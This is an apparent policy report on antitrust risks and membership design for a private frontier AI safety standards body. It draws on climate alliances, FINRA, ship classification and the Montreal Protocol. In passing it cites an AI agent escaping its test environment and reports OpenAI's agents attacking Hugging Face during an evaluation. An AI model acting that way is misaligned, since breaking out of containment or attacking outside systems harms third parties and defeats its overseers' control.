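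What a firm does after leaving is better evidence of its motives than the reason it gives. A firm that leaves only for legal reasons can keep the same target on its own. Munich Re said it would continue to pursue its climate goals. In February 2025, about two months after leaving its climate alliance, Wells Fargo abandoned its 2050 target for the emissions it finances. It had no antitrust reason to do that, so cost or politics probably mattered more.

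The truck makers clearly wanted to leave the partnership. They had complained about California's rules for years and had signed mainly to get better terms from a regulator that could otherwise impose worse ones. After Congress removed that threat in June 2025, they went well beyond resigning and asked a court to strike down the agreement. They would probably have abandoned it even without the FTC's investigation, although Mintz's *The Trump Administration Dismantles California's "Clean Truck Partnership"* (2026) credits antitrust law with ending the partnership. The investigation mostly made it harder for them to sign another such agreement.

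Antitrust pressure therefore seems to work best on members that are already unsure. It may well have been decisive for several insurers. For most of the banks and all of the truck makers it was probably a secondary reason, and the car makers ignored it because they liked their deal.

### Which weaknesses an AI body would share

The agreements differed in ways that affected how easily officials could attack them. The last column below shows how a private AI safety body, such as SAFA, would compare if it adopted a thirty-day testing rule.

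| Feature | Car deal | Truck partnership | Climate alliances | AI body with a thirty-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' share of the market | About 30% | About 99% | Varied by market | Probably most of the leading models |
| Limits on output | Emissions limits, with no sales caps | Sales caps and a zero-emission requirement | Targets that implied less coal, oil and gas | A delay to each release |
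| Pressure on customers | None | None | Insured and financed companies expected to cut emissions | None, unless the body also binds firms that buy or host models |
| Basis in law | A state's agreement | A state's agreement, meant to last even if the state lacked authority | None | None |

The car deal had the fewest of these weaknesses and the only good outcome, but three cases are too few to tell which weakness matters most. All three also faced a hostile administration or hostile state officials. An AI body could remove every legal weakness and still receive a letter, and the FTC's chairman is already wary of antitrust exemptions for AI companies.

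The delay in releasing models would be an AI body's greatest antitrust risk, because officials could call it a restriction of output. The body could answer that customers still get the same models a month later, whereas the states accuse the asset managers of trying to reduce coal production permanently. Rules on reporting incidents or qualifying auditors would be much safer because they don't stop developers from selling their models.

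AI developers could also write a Dead Hand Provision. For example, members of a safety body might promise one another to keep publishing safety frameworks, as California now requires, even if Congress overrides the state's law. This would be less risky than the truck makers' promise because publishing a framework does not limit sales. If they made the same promise about a state rule that delayed releases, the FTC could reuse much of its argument. Each developer could avoid the problem by deciding alone to keep following the rule. In its letter to the FTC, Daimler expressly kept its right to seek California certification "voluntarily and unilaterally".

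A body could also bar its members from enforcing the rules against one another, which would meet the FTC's other main objection to the truck agreement. But a developer losing customers to a cheating rival has the strongest reason to complain, and often the expertise to notice the cheating. If members could not sue one another, the body would need its own staff or an outside inspector to detect and pursue violations.

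The insurers' alliance dropped its compulsory targets only after most of its largest members had left. A safety body could act sooner by agreeing in advance to suspend any rule that officials challenge, while keeping its other rules in force. That would give nervous members a reason to stay, but it would also let an attorney general suspend the thirty-day rule just by sending a letter challenging it.

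## US antitrust law and a frontier AI standards body

The truck makers and insurers had working agreements before officials attacked them. In AI, four customers sued over an alleged agreement to slow down before any shared standards body had written a rule. Their case may well fail, but American law leaves developers unsure how far they can cooperate on safety, and the risk depends heavily on what they agree to do.

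### Why safety alone is no defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which stopped clients from comparing prices. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to cut corners on design, which would endanger the public.

Without considering whether this was true, the Supreme Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". The Court reasoned that almost any product can hurt somebody if its maker is careless, so an exception for dangerous goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Anyone who thinks competition in a market is too dangerous has to persuade Congress.

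The Court did accept that professional rules can help competition work. Under the rule of reason as stated in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), a claimant must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can respond by showing a benefit to competition, and the claimant can still win by showing that a less restrictive rule would have achieved the same benefit.

To defend its rules under antitrust law, a safety body has to present safety as something buyers want. That is easy for a test that catches a model deleting its user's files but hard for one that catches a model helping a stranger build a weapon, so the legal defence is weakest for the rules that matter most to the public.

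### Shared tests and incident reports

Developers run the least antitrust risk when they share tests and reports of accidents. Sharing costs less than separate testing and finds faults sooner. The main danger is that rivals learn one another's plans. A report that an AI agent escaped from its test environment through a particular software flaw reveals little about the developer's plans. If the report adds that the agent ran on a model due out in March, competitors learn the release date. A neutral body could remove such details before passing the report on, and a court would ask why if it did not.

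The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks with little antitrust risk. According to Mondaq, their statement covered information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, output or strategic plans. AI incident reports are fairly similar to the technical information it covered.

Developers have still been cautious. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already public. Felstead suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. Testing only public models is a loss for safety, because testing helps most before release.

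The antitrust risk rises when members get something valuable that outsiders cannot. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets a group of organisations use its Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* relays an argument from the website ProMarket that this exclusive access could breach Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Anthropic could reply that a model good at finding flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, so a court would probably look at how Anthropic chose the members.

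### Common thresholds for release

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed thresholds at which a model would need extra checks. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate would need agreed certifications before its developer could proceed.

The legal risk depends mostly on what a member may do if its model fails the body's standard. If the member can still release the model without a certificate, customers can decide for themselves whether to use it, and the body has a good chance under the rule of reason. If members have promised not to release such models, rivals have jointly kept a product off the market. A claimant would then argue that withholding the certificate is a less restrictive alternative. The body could answer that a certificate does not protect people who never buy the model, but after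 *Professional Engineers* a court may not accept that justification.

The choice of threshold can also hurt outsiders. Suppose three founding companies set it just above the level their own latest models have reached, so that only a fourth company's next model needs certification. They might have good technical reasons, but few judges would accept those reasons without evidence. A threshold that independent experts set a year in advance would be much easier to defend.

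### Limits on the pace of development

Agreements to slow development carry the most antitrust risk. Amodei suggested that developers could coordinate on how much computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, and how far they use AI to improve AI. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output and, if the court found no other purpose, hold it illegal per se.

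In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court called limits on price and output the "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act prohibits. But it applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football, because teams cannot play a sport without agreeing on some rules. AI developers can build models without agreeing on common rules, so they would struggle to use that exception.

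A better argument for the developers is that the agreement is too novel for the per se rule. Judges are wary of applying that rule to conduct they have not seen before. The agreement is also not a simple cut in output, because developers that release new models more slowly may still sell more and more use of their existing ones. But under the rule of reason, the developers would have to identify a benefit to competition. If they argued that the agreement avoids a dangerous race, they would come very close to arguing that competition itself is unreasonable, so they would probably lose under either test.

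The thirty-day testing rule is harder to classify. It delays every release, but only for a fixed period, and members can train their next models in the meantime. It is probably closer to a release threshold than to a limit on pace, particularly if a proper test takes thirty days. A rule that made members wait thirty days after the test finished would look much worse under antitrust law.

One company's promise about its pace of development can also turn into an agreement. OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance.

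### When a volunteer misuses the body's name

A standards body can owe antitrust damages for a scheme it knew nothing about, as happened in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society published a boiler safety code that many states and cities had adopted as law. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and it had won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the part of the code covering these devices.

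He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society whether a cut-off with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, was acceptable. The chairman then drafted the society's reply, which implied that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The volunteers had apparent authority, meaning outsiders could reasonably think they spoke for the society. The Court said such an organisation can be "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity", and that liability would encourage it to supervise its volunteers.

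An AI body would face the same problem, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them. If an engineer on loan from one member wrote on the body's letterhead that a newcomer's model was unsafe, and the member's sales team sent the letter to customers, the body might owe triple damages. It could greatly reduce this risk by barring engineers from judging their employers' rivals and having a second, independent person approve every ruling.

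### Amodei's request for a waiver

Amodei raised the legal problem in his essay of 12 September 2026, writing that the US government should mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he said the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

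Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he cited the airline industry as a precedent for companies helping one another with safety.

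The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Amodei also wanted coordination on pace, where the legal risk is greatest, and Holland & Knight quotes him as calling some of it "legally challenging". Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, which might require only shared tests. Amodei's first step, independent evaluators based inside each company, needs no waiver either, and Anthropic committed to it on its own.

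### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Six days after the essay, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a class action in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paid subscribers to those services nationwide. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) of breaching Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They say this makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

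Stan found no leaked documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint, which describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint alleges that Amodei's essay was the offer, that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind accepted it the same day, and that Lehane confirmed it three days later. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also rely on a July statement in which senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

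The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption, but they object to the companies deciding together to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their claim that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". That claim is essentially the holding of *Professional Engineers*.

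The plaintiffs rely on sound law, but their evidence of an agreement is thin. Praising a competitor's essay is not obviously a promise to do what it proposes. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. But someone who says an agreement needs the government's permission may well mean that he has not made it yet. The July statement is even weaker evidence, because it called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, and companies may lawfully ask for laws together.

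The plaintiffs also have to connect any slowdown to the alleged agreement. OpenAI had its own reason to slow down, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. It had already paused some training after that attack and before the essay appeared. Six days is also very little time for a slowdown to make a chatbot noticeably worse than it would have been.

The potential damages are still large enough to worry a company. If a proven slowdown reduced the value of a subscription by one dollar a month for 30 million people, they would lose $360 million a year. A court would triple that to more than $1 billion.

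By early December 2026, the court had probably not decided whether the case could proceed. Defendants in a federal class action often have about two months to respond, and the judge then needs written arguments from both sides. Until the court rules, the complaint shows only what a claimant is willing to allege.

### Officials, former officials and experts

Enforcers have been more willing to give advice than to grant a waiver. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, took over direct oversight of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in late June, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. On 17 September he said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He also promised a meeting to any leading developer with a concern, and said none had asked for one.

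That had changed by 7 October. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations and would presumably be harder to get.

"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, meaning that companies asking for both wanted protection from competitors. His suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that the government imposes on everybody does not require an agreement between companies, so it needs no antitrust exemption. But a company might honestly want both if it expected legislation to take years and wanted to act in the meantime.

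Two enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said existing law covered dangerous products and contained "no AI exemption". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". He is broadly right about shared tests, but his further claim that companies can make safe products without coordinating is more doubtful, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers.

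Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme. If such a law required testing, developers would not need an agreement among themselves to do it.

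For *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another wanted guidance because, in that expert's view, *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents officials from weighing safety against lost competition at all. The Chamber gives neither names nor a count, so the survey shows the range of expert opinion better than it shows how many experts hold each view.

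### The missing guidelines

The two agencies had guidelines on collaboration between competitors for more than twenty years, but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In February 2026 the agencies began a public inquiry into a replacement. Comments closed in May, and no new guidelines had appeared by July, according to aicentral. The agencies had probably still not issued any by mid-November, when the Chamber's experts were asking for guidance.

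Restoring the old text would give a body of leading developers only limited assurance. The guidelines contained "safety zones", in which the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. The general zone covered collaborations whose participants held no more than 20 per cent of the market. A separate zone for research applied if at least three independent rivals outside the collaboration could do similar work. A safety body could perhaps have used the research zone, but only while at least three capable developers stayed out. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se.

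### What existing law offers and withholds

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter makes a federal case unlikely and may influence a judge. It does not bind private claimants or state attorneys general, and a later administration can take a different view, as one did with the IEEE's patent policy. The department reviews only proposed conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been talking for weeks by mid-September, so a request might have to be limited to their future plans, leaving their earlier talks unprotected.

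The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research more lasting protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason, and participants that notify the government in time owe only actual damages rather than triple damages. In the earlier example, an expected legal cost of $450 million led a leading developer to leave. Without tripling, that cost would be $150 million. The developer would then expect to gain a total of $410 million by leaving and lose $700 million, so it would stay. But Felstead notes that the statute excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests that Congress could extend it to pauses that respond to a specific danger, if they are temporary and open to review.

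The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended similar protection to bodies that write voluntary standards, including when those bodies test products against their standards. A qualifying body must be open, balance the interests of those affected, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and decide by consensus. A body run by three developers might lack balance, which would be enough to disqualify it. The Act would protect a qualifying body from triple damages in a case like *Hydrolevel*, but it expressly excludes participating companies. It would therefore not protect a leading developer, which has the most money to lose.

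States can grant full immunity under the state-action doctrine, but the conditions are demanding. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), practising dentists held most seats on a state board that sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in that market.

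California could not protect an AI standards body from antitrust liability just by giving it an official title. State officials would need to understand each contested test well enough to overrule the developers' engineers, so the state would have to hire much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

These protections apply very unevenly to the three kinds of agreement.

| Protection | Shared tests and incident reports | Thresholds for release | Limits on pace |
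|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Likely, if the developers exclude commercial plans | Possible, if members stay free to release | Unlikely |
| Cooperative research statute | Covers joint research and testing | Excludes a promise not to release | Excluded |
| 2004 standards statute | Covers the body, not its members | Covers the body if the standard is voluntary | Probably none |
| Active state supervision | Available but hardly necessary | Available if a state adopts the rule | Available in principle |

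Informal encouragement from the White House provides no immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus petrol to support prices and said that federal officials knew of the scheme. The Supreme Court held that officials could not exempt the scheme by tacitly approving it. The administration's reported advice that SAFA's planners should agree on standards among themselves would not be a defence either.

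The Defense Production Act comes closest to the waiver that Amodei wanted. It lets the President sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow the agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. President Trump seems unlikely to use it to slow AI, since he has called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

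Developers have more room to coordinate than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests, as the antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. But they can mostly coordinate only on tests and reports, and none of these routes is a quick and dependable way to agree on the pace of AI development.

### How uncertainty affects the decision to join

A developer that wants to join can manage much of the antitrust risk by starting with shared tests. Recruiting the last few leading developers is harder. Each one makes the body more useful but also more vulnerable to a lawsuit, because it adds to the members' combined market share and leaves customers with fewer alternatives. Plaintiffs would have the most to gain from suing the largest developer, so it may reasonably ask for a business review letter before it signs, which could delay the launch by months.

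A developer that does not want to join a standards body can use the legal uncertainty to justify staying out. It can say that its lawyers advised against membership, and outsiders cannot read the advice or point to a judgment that proves it wrong. *Buist* makes this explanation more believable because the plaintiffs sued companies whose leaders had publicly welcomed Amodei's essay, but not Meta or Nvidia, which opposed a common standards body.

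If a developer cites antitrust law as its reason for not participating, the standards body could test that claim by offering a limited membership that covers only shared tests and incident reports. Current and past federal enforcers have largely accepted this kind of work. A developer that refused the limited membership, and would not run the same tests on its own, would have trouble blaming antitrust law.

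Woodward said that no developer had asked him for a meeting, which could mean either that the companies were not very worried about the law or that they feared a request would be used against them. The next day, the plaintiffs in *Buist* cited Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence against his company.

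## Making membership compulsory or valuable

Four designs can keep members in a safety body without relying on penalties. A law can make membership compulsory, or customers can require the body's certificate. The body can write rules that bind nobody until enough producers have joined, so that a firm gets no head start by leaving. A government can impose similar duties on everyone, so a firm that leaves escapes little. In the leaving inequality, these designs either reduce what a developer gains by leaving or increase what it loses. Other industries have tried all four, though a determined leading firm could defeat any of them.

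### Brokers who have to belong

Congress allowed American brokers to form a self-regulatory body in 1938. Joining was voluntary, but members could deal with outsiders only at the prices they charged the public, so a broker that stayed out lost the trade discount. For some years a broker could also avoid the body by accepting direct supervision from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, but Congress ended that option in 1983. The body's successor, FINRA, can fine, suspend and expel brokers, and for most of them expulsion means leaving the business. A leading broker therefore gains nothing by threatening to resign, and has to argue or lobby against any rule it dislikes.

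The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can rewrite them, and hears appeals from its disciplinary decisions. A broker that loses its appeal to the SEC can go to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

The SEC once supervised the securities industry less closely. An essay from the Cato Institute quotes an early chairman, William O. Douglas, who wanted government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power over the industry's rules and discipline. The essay predicts that an AI version of FINRA would also come under closer government control over time.

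The Constitution also bars Congress from giving a private body power over unwilling firms unless a public agency keeps the final say. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered that Alpine Securities, a Utah broker that FINRA had accused of misusing customers' money, be expelled. While Alpine appealed, FINRA alleged that Alpine had broken an interim order thousands of times. Alpine sued after FINRA began a fast-track case to expel it at once.

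In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would very likely have destroyed the firm, so a review afterward would have come too late. The ruling was preliminary and let FINRA continue its case against Alpine.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. FINRA changed its rules the same day, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*. An expulsion now takes effect only after the SEC finishes its review, or after thirty days if the broker doesn't request one.

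This delay matters more in AI than in broking. Suppose that a compulsory AI body expels a developer for releasing a model without the thirty-day test. The developer asks the agency for a review and keeps selling the model during the six months this takes, which gives it the head start it wanted. The Cato Institute suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for such reviews and decide in advance whether a model may stay on sale, with interim safeguards, during an appeal. The public agency could also suspend the model directly, which would avoid the problem in *Alpine* but require officials who understand the tests.

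A leading developer could also argue that the membership rule does not cover it. Dozens of trading firms, some very large, stayed out of FINRA for years by using an exemption for brokers that belonged to a stock exchange, until the SEC narrowed it in 2023. Thomas would require membership of any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold only a handful of models now exceed. He would let the public supervisor change the threshold and bring in companies that had organized themselves to avoid it.

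The supervisor is another weak point. Thomas notes that the President can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. A developer with allies in the White House might remain a member and get the supervisor to veto whatever the developer disliked. Thomas would therefore give most seats on the body's board to independent governors, whom only the board could remove.

SAFA's planners have copied FINRA's functions but not the legal requirement to join. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported a plan for an AI standards body under the SEC's supervision, according to Fortune (2026). The stalled executive order could have encouraged such a body, but Thomas thinks only legislation could make membership compulsory. He also proposes funding the body with a charge on companies that supply computing power. Developers would pay it through their computing bills whether or not they were members, so none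 could save money by leaving.

### Ships that cannot trade without a certificate

Shipping relies more on customers than on compulsion. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas, are private organisations that write technical rules for ships, inspect the ships, and certify (or "class") those that pass. Most of the large societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members class over 90 per cent of the world's cargo tonnage. Shipowners resemble AI developers in their position, and the societies resemble auditors.

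A ship without a class certificate can hardly trade. Ports can detain it, and under the usual London cargo insurance clause, standard rates apply only if an approved society, normally an IACS member, has classed the ship. But the owner chooses the society and pays it, so a society that orders an expensive repair may lose the customer to a more lenient society.

IACS has a rule against this, *PR1A* (2021). The new society must ask the old one which inspections and repairs are outstanding. Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* explains that for ships at least 15 years old, the old society must itself confirm that all overdue work is done. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, recommends the same approach to governments in its *Guidelines for Administrations to ensure the adequacy of transfer of class-related matters*. The new society should not issue even an interim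 certificate until the overdue work is done.

Suppose a society orders the owner of a 17-year-old tanker to replace some corroded steel by 1 March. If the owner applies to another society on 10 March, the repair is overdue, and the first society must approve the repair before the ship can transfer. If the owner applies in February, the ship can transfer, but the new society takes over the same deadline and must carry out a full survey of the tanker, including its hull below the waterline. If the owner stays with the first society and ignores the order, that society can suspend and withdraw the ship's class under an IACS procedure for overdue repairs, *PR1C* (2019).

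The transfer rule works only for recorded defects. The tanker *Erika* moved from Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA in 1998, when both belonged to IACS, which already had the rule. The *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil, and French courts later held RINA partly responsible. A large shipowner could exploit the same weakness by pressing its society not to record a defect.

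The EU responded by supervising the societies. A society needs EU recognition before a member state can authorise it to do official inspections (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2009/391*). The European Commission assesses the societies periodically and can penalise them or withdraw recognition (European Commission, 2016).

#### Opening the club

A certificate that customers insist on also gives existing certifiers power over newcomers. In 2009 the European Commission was concerned that the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) might have kept other societies from joining, from taking part in its technical working groups, and from seeing the documents behind its rules. IACS offered to change, and that October the Commission made its promises binding without deciding whether IACS had broken the law. The Commission could fine IACS up to 10 per cent of its turnover for breaking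 them, according to *Commission paves way for more competition in ship classification market* (European Commission, 2009).

IACS's *Commitments Offered to the European Commission* sets out the ten membership criteria that IACS adopted, including experience of inspecting ships under construction and independence from shipowners and shipbuilders. A society that met every criterion except a record of contributing staff to IACS's technical work could join without voting rights, and would gain them after three years if it contributed. An independent board would hear appeals from any society that IACS rejected, suspended or expelled.

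IACS also promised to let non-members have their compliance audited by independent certifiers, on the same terms as members. Non-members could join the working groups, with the same information and chance to speak as members, and could use IACS's published rules for free. A society could therefore get much of the benefit of IACS's technical work without joining. IACS has since admitted societies from India, Croatia, Poland and Turkey, so societies could meet the new criteria in practice.

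#### A transfer rule for AI auditors

The White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor, and nothing in it stops a company from changing auditors to escape a bad finding. Suppose an auditor gives a developer sixty days to fix a flaw in how it protects its model weights, and the developer dismisses the auditor on day fifty. A transfer rule would make the next auditor take over the finding and its deadline. If the developer dismissed the auditor on day seventy, after the deadline, that auditor would have to confirm the repair before anyone else could certify the company. SAFA plans to set qualifications for auditors, and it could require them to follow this rule. The developer would need a quick appeal, since a dismissed auditor might refuse out of spite to approve a repair.

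AI lacks the customers who make the shipping system work, because few buyers or insurers yet refuse an uncertified model. Insurers have long had similar leverage over nuclear plants. The federal government could start by buying only from developers that meet the standard, as Thomas suggests. But if a leading developer's model were much better than its rivals', buyers would press for an exception, which might defeat the requirement.

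A developer can also use a model internally without selling it, whereas a merchant ship has to enter a port to earn money. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a certificate required only for sale would not have prevented the attack.

### Rules that wait for enough members

A firm may be willing to follow a strict rule if its rivals do, but afraid to go first. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, addressed the same fear among countries. It would take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). A country that ratified early would not be bound until enough others had ratified too.

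In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains how such a threshold can also remove the gain from leaving. A country that abandons a treaty normally benefits from the restraint of those that remain. But if its departure takes membership below the threshold and the treaty lapses, the country loses that benefit because the others no longer restrain themselves.

Suppose the thirty-day testing rule applies only while members hold at least 70 per cent of the market. The developer with 40 per cent and two of those with 15 per cent join, giving them exactly 70 per cent. If any of the three leaves, the rule ends for all of them. With the original figures, the leaver saves $100 million in compliance costs but gets no head start. It loses $1.1 billion from the race that follows and the loss of membership benefits, so even a small firm now stays.

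The threshold does not attract the other two developers, which can release their models a month early while the members test theirs. If one of them joined, the members would hold 85 per cent, and any small firm could leave without ending the rule. Raising the threshold to 100 per cent would mean that any member's departure ended the rule, but it would also give every developer a veto. The threat to end the rule might also not be credible, because the other four members might well prefer to keep testing if one small firm left.

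Barrett therefore emphasizes trade restrictions. From 1990, the Montreal Protocol barred its parties from importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and it later barred exports to them. These restrictions hurt outsiders more as membership grew, because each new party closed another market to them.

In AI, governments could create a similar effect by keeping untested models out of their markets. In the earlier example, a small firm expected to gain $260 million by leaving the safety body. Suppose that it would lose $400 million if every market shut it out, and proportionately less if only some did. If governments with 55 per cent of the world market take part, leaving would cost the firm $220 million, so it would still leave. At 70 per cent, leaving would cost it $280 million, so it would stay. The gain and the loss are equal at 65 per cent, so the governments should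 set their own threshold a little higher.

Governments also have to be willing to carry out the threat. Barrett thought they were in the ozone case, because banning imports from outsiders stopped CFC production from moving abroad. Governments that had made their own developers wait thirty days would have a similar reason to exclude untested foreign models.

#### Why the ozone treaty succeeded

Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the world has stopped making nearly all the chemicals the treaty originally covered. The trade limits probably helped. South Korea, for example, had a growing CFC industry and exported products containing CFCs, and it joined in 1992.

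Cutting CFCs was an easier problem than AI safety. American officials estimated that the United States would benefit from the cuts even if it acted alone. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch and gave them ten extra years to do it. Substitutes were on the way, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected to sell them. A developer that spends thirty days testing a model has no comparable substitute to sell in the meantime.

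The treaty's exception for non-members is worth copying. Parties could trade with a country that had not joined if they determined that it met the treaty's requirements. The trade limits therefore penalised countries for lax rules rather than for staying out. This fits the European view that a safety body should not penalise a developer for moving to another body that tests just as well.

#### Thresholds for AI companies

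AI developers already make safety promises that depend on what other developers do, but they don't specify how much of the market must abandon a safeguard before they can too. Under the safety policies of OpenAI and Google, one small, reckless developer could lead both to loosen their safeguards. If the companies instead agreed to keep a safeguard as long as developers with 70 per cent of the market kept it, a small firm's defection would not release them from the agreement.

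A leading developer can stop an agreement from reaching its threshold by refusing to sign. In the example, the four small firms together hold only 60 per cent, so the rule never takes effect without the largest firm. That firm can then demand a weaker rule in return for its signature. If the others lower the threshold to 60 per cent, they can begin without it, but they must then wait thirty days while the market leader does not have to.

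The trade limits should also come from governments. If the developers agreed to keep outsiders' models off the market, they would risk a lawsuit for a group boycott. LaForge and Orr's proposal that middle powers make market access conditional on testing could be a starting point, and a threshold would also help there. India or Brazil might hesitate to exclude the newest models on its own, but either could safely promise to do so once enough other countries had promised the same.

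### Laws that follow the leaver

A law that applies to every developer reduces what a firm can gain by leaving a safety body. If a law required twenty of the thirty days of testing, a developer that left would get a head start of only ten days. Its models would still get most of the testing, so its departure would also do less harm.

No current law guarantees twenty days, and the main ones differ a good deal in strength.

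| Law | When it applies | What a developer outside the body must still do | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate its most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
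| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Australia's proposal | No date yet | Allow independent evaluation, report incidents, publish a safety framework | Undecided |

The EU's law is the only one in force with penalties large enough to affect a leading developer's decision. A company with annual sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. In the earlier example, a developer gained $500 million by leaving while its rivals kept testing, so the maximum fine would exceed that gain if the company were certain to receive it. The Commission can also test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. But it has had these powers only since August, and a developer might reasonably doubt that it will use them in full.

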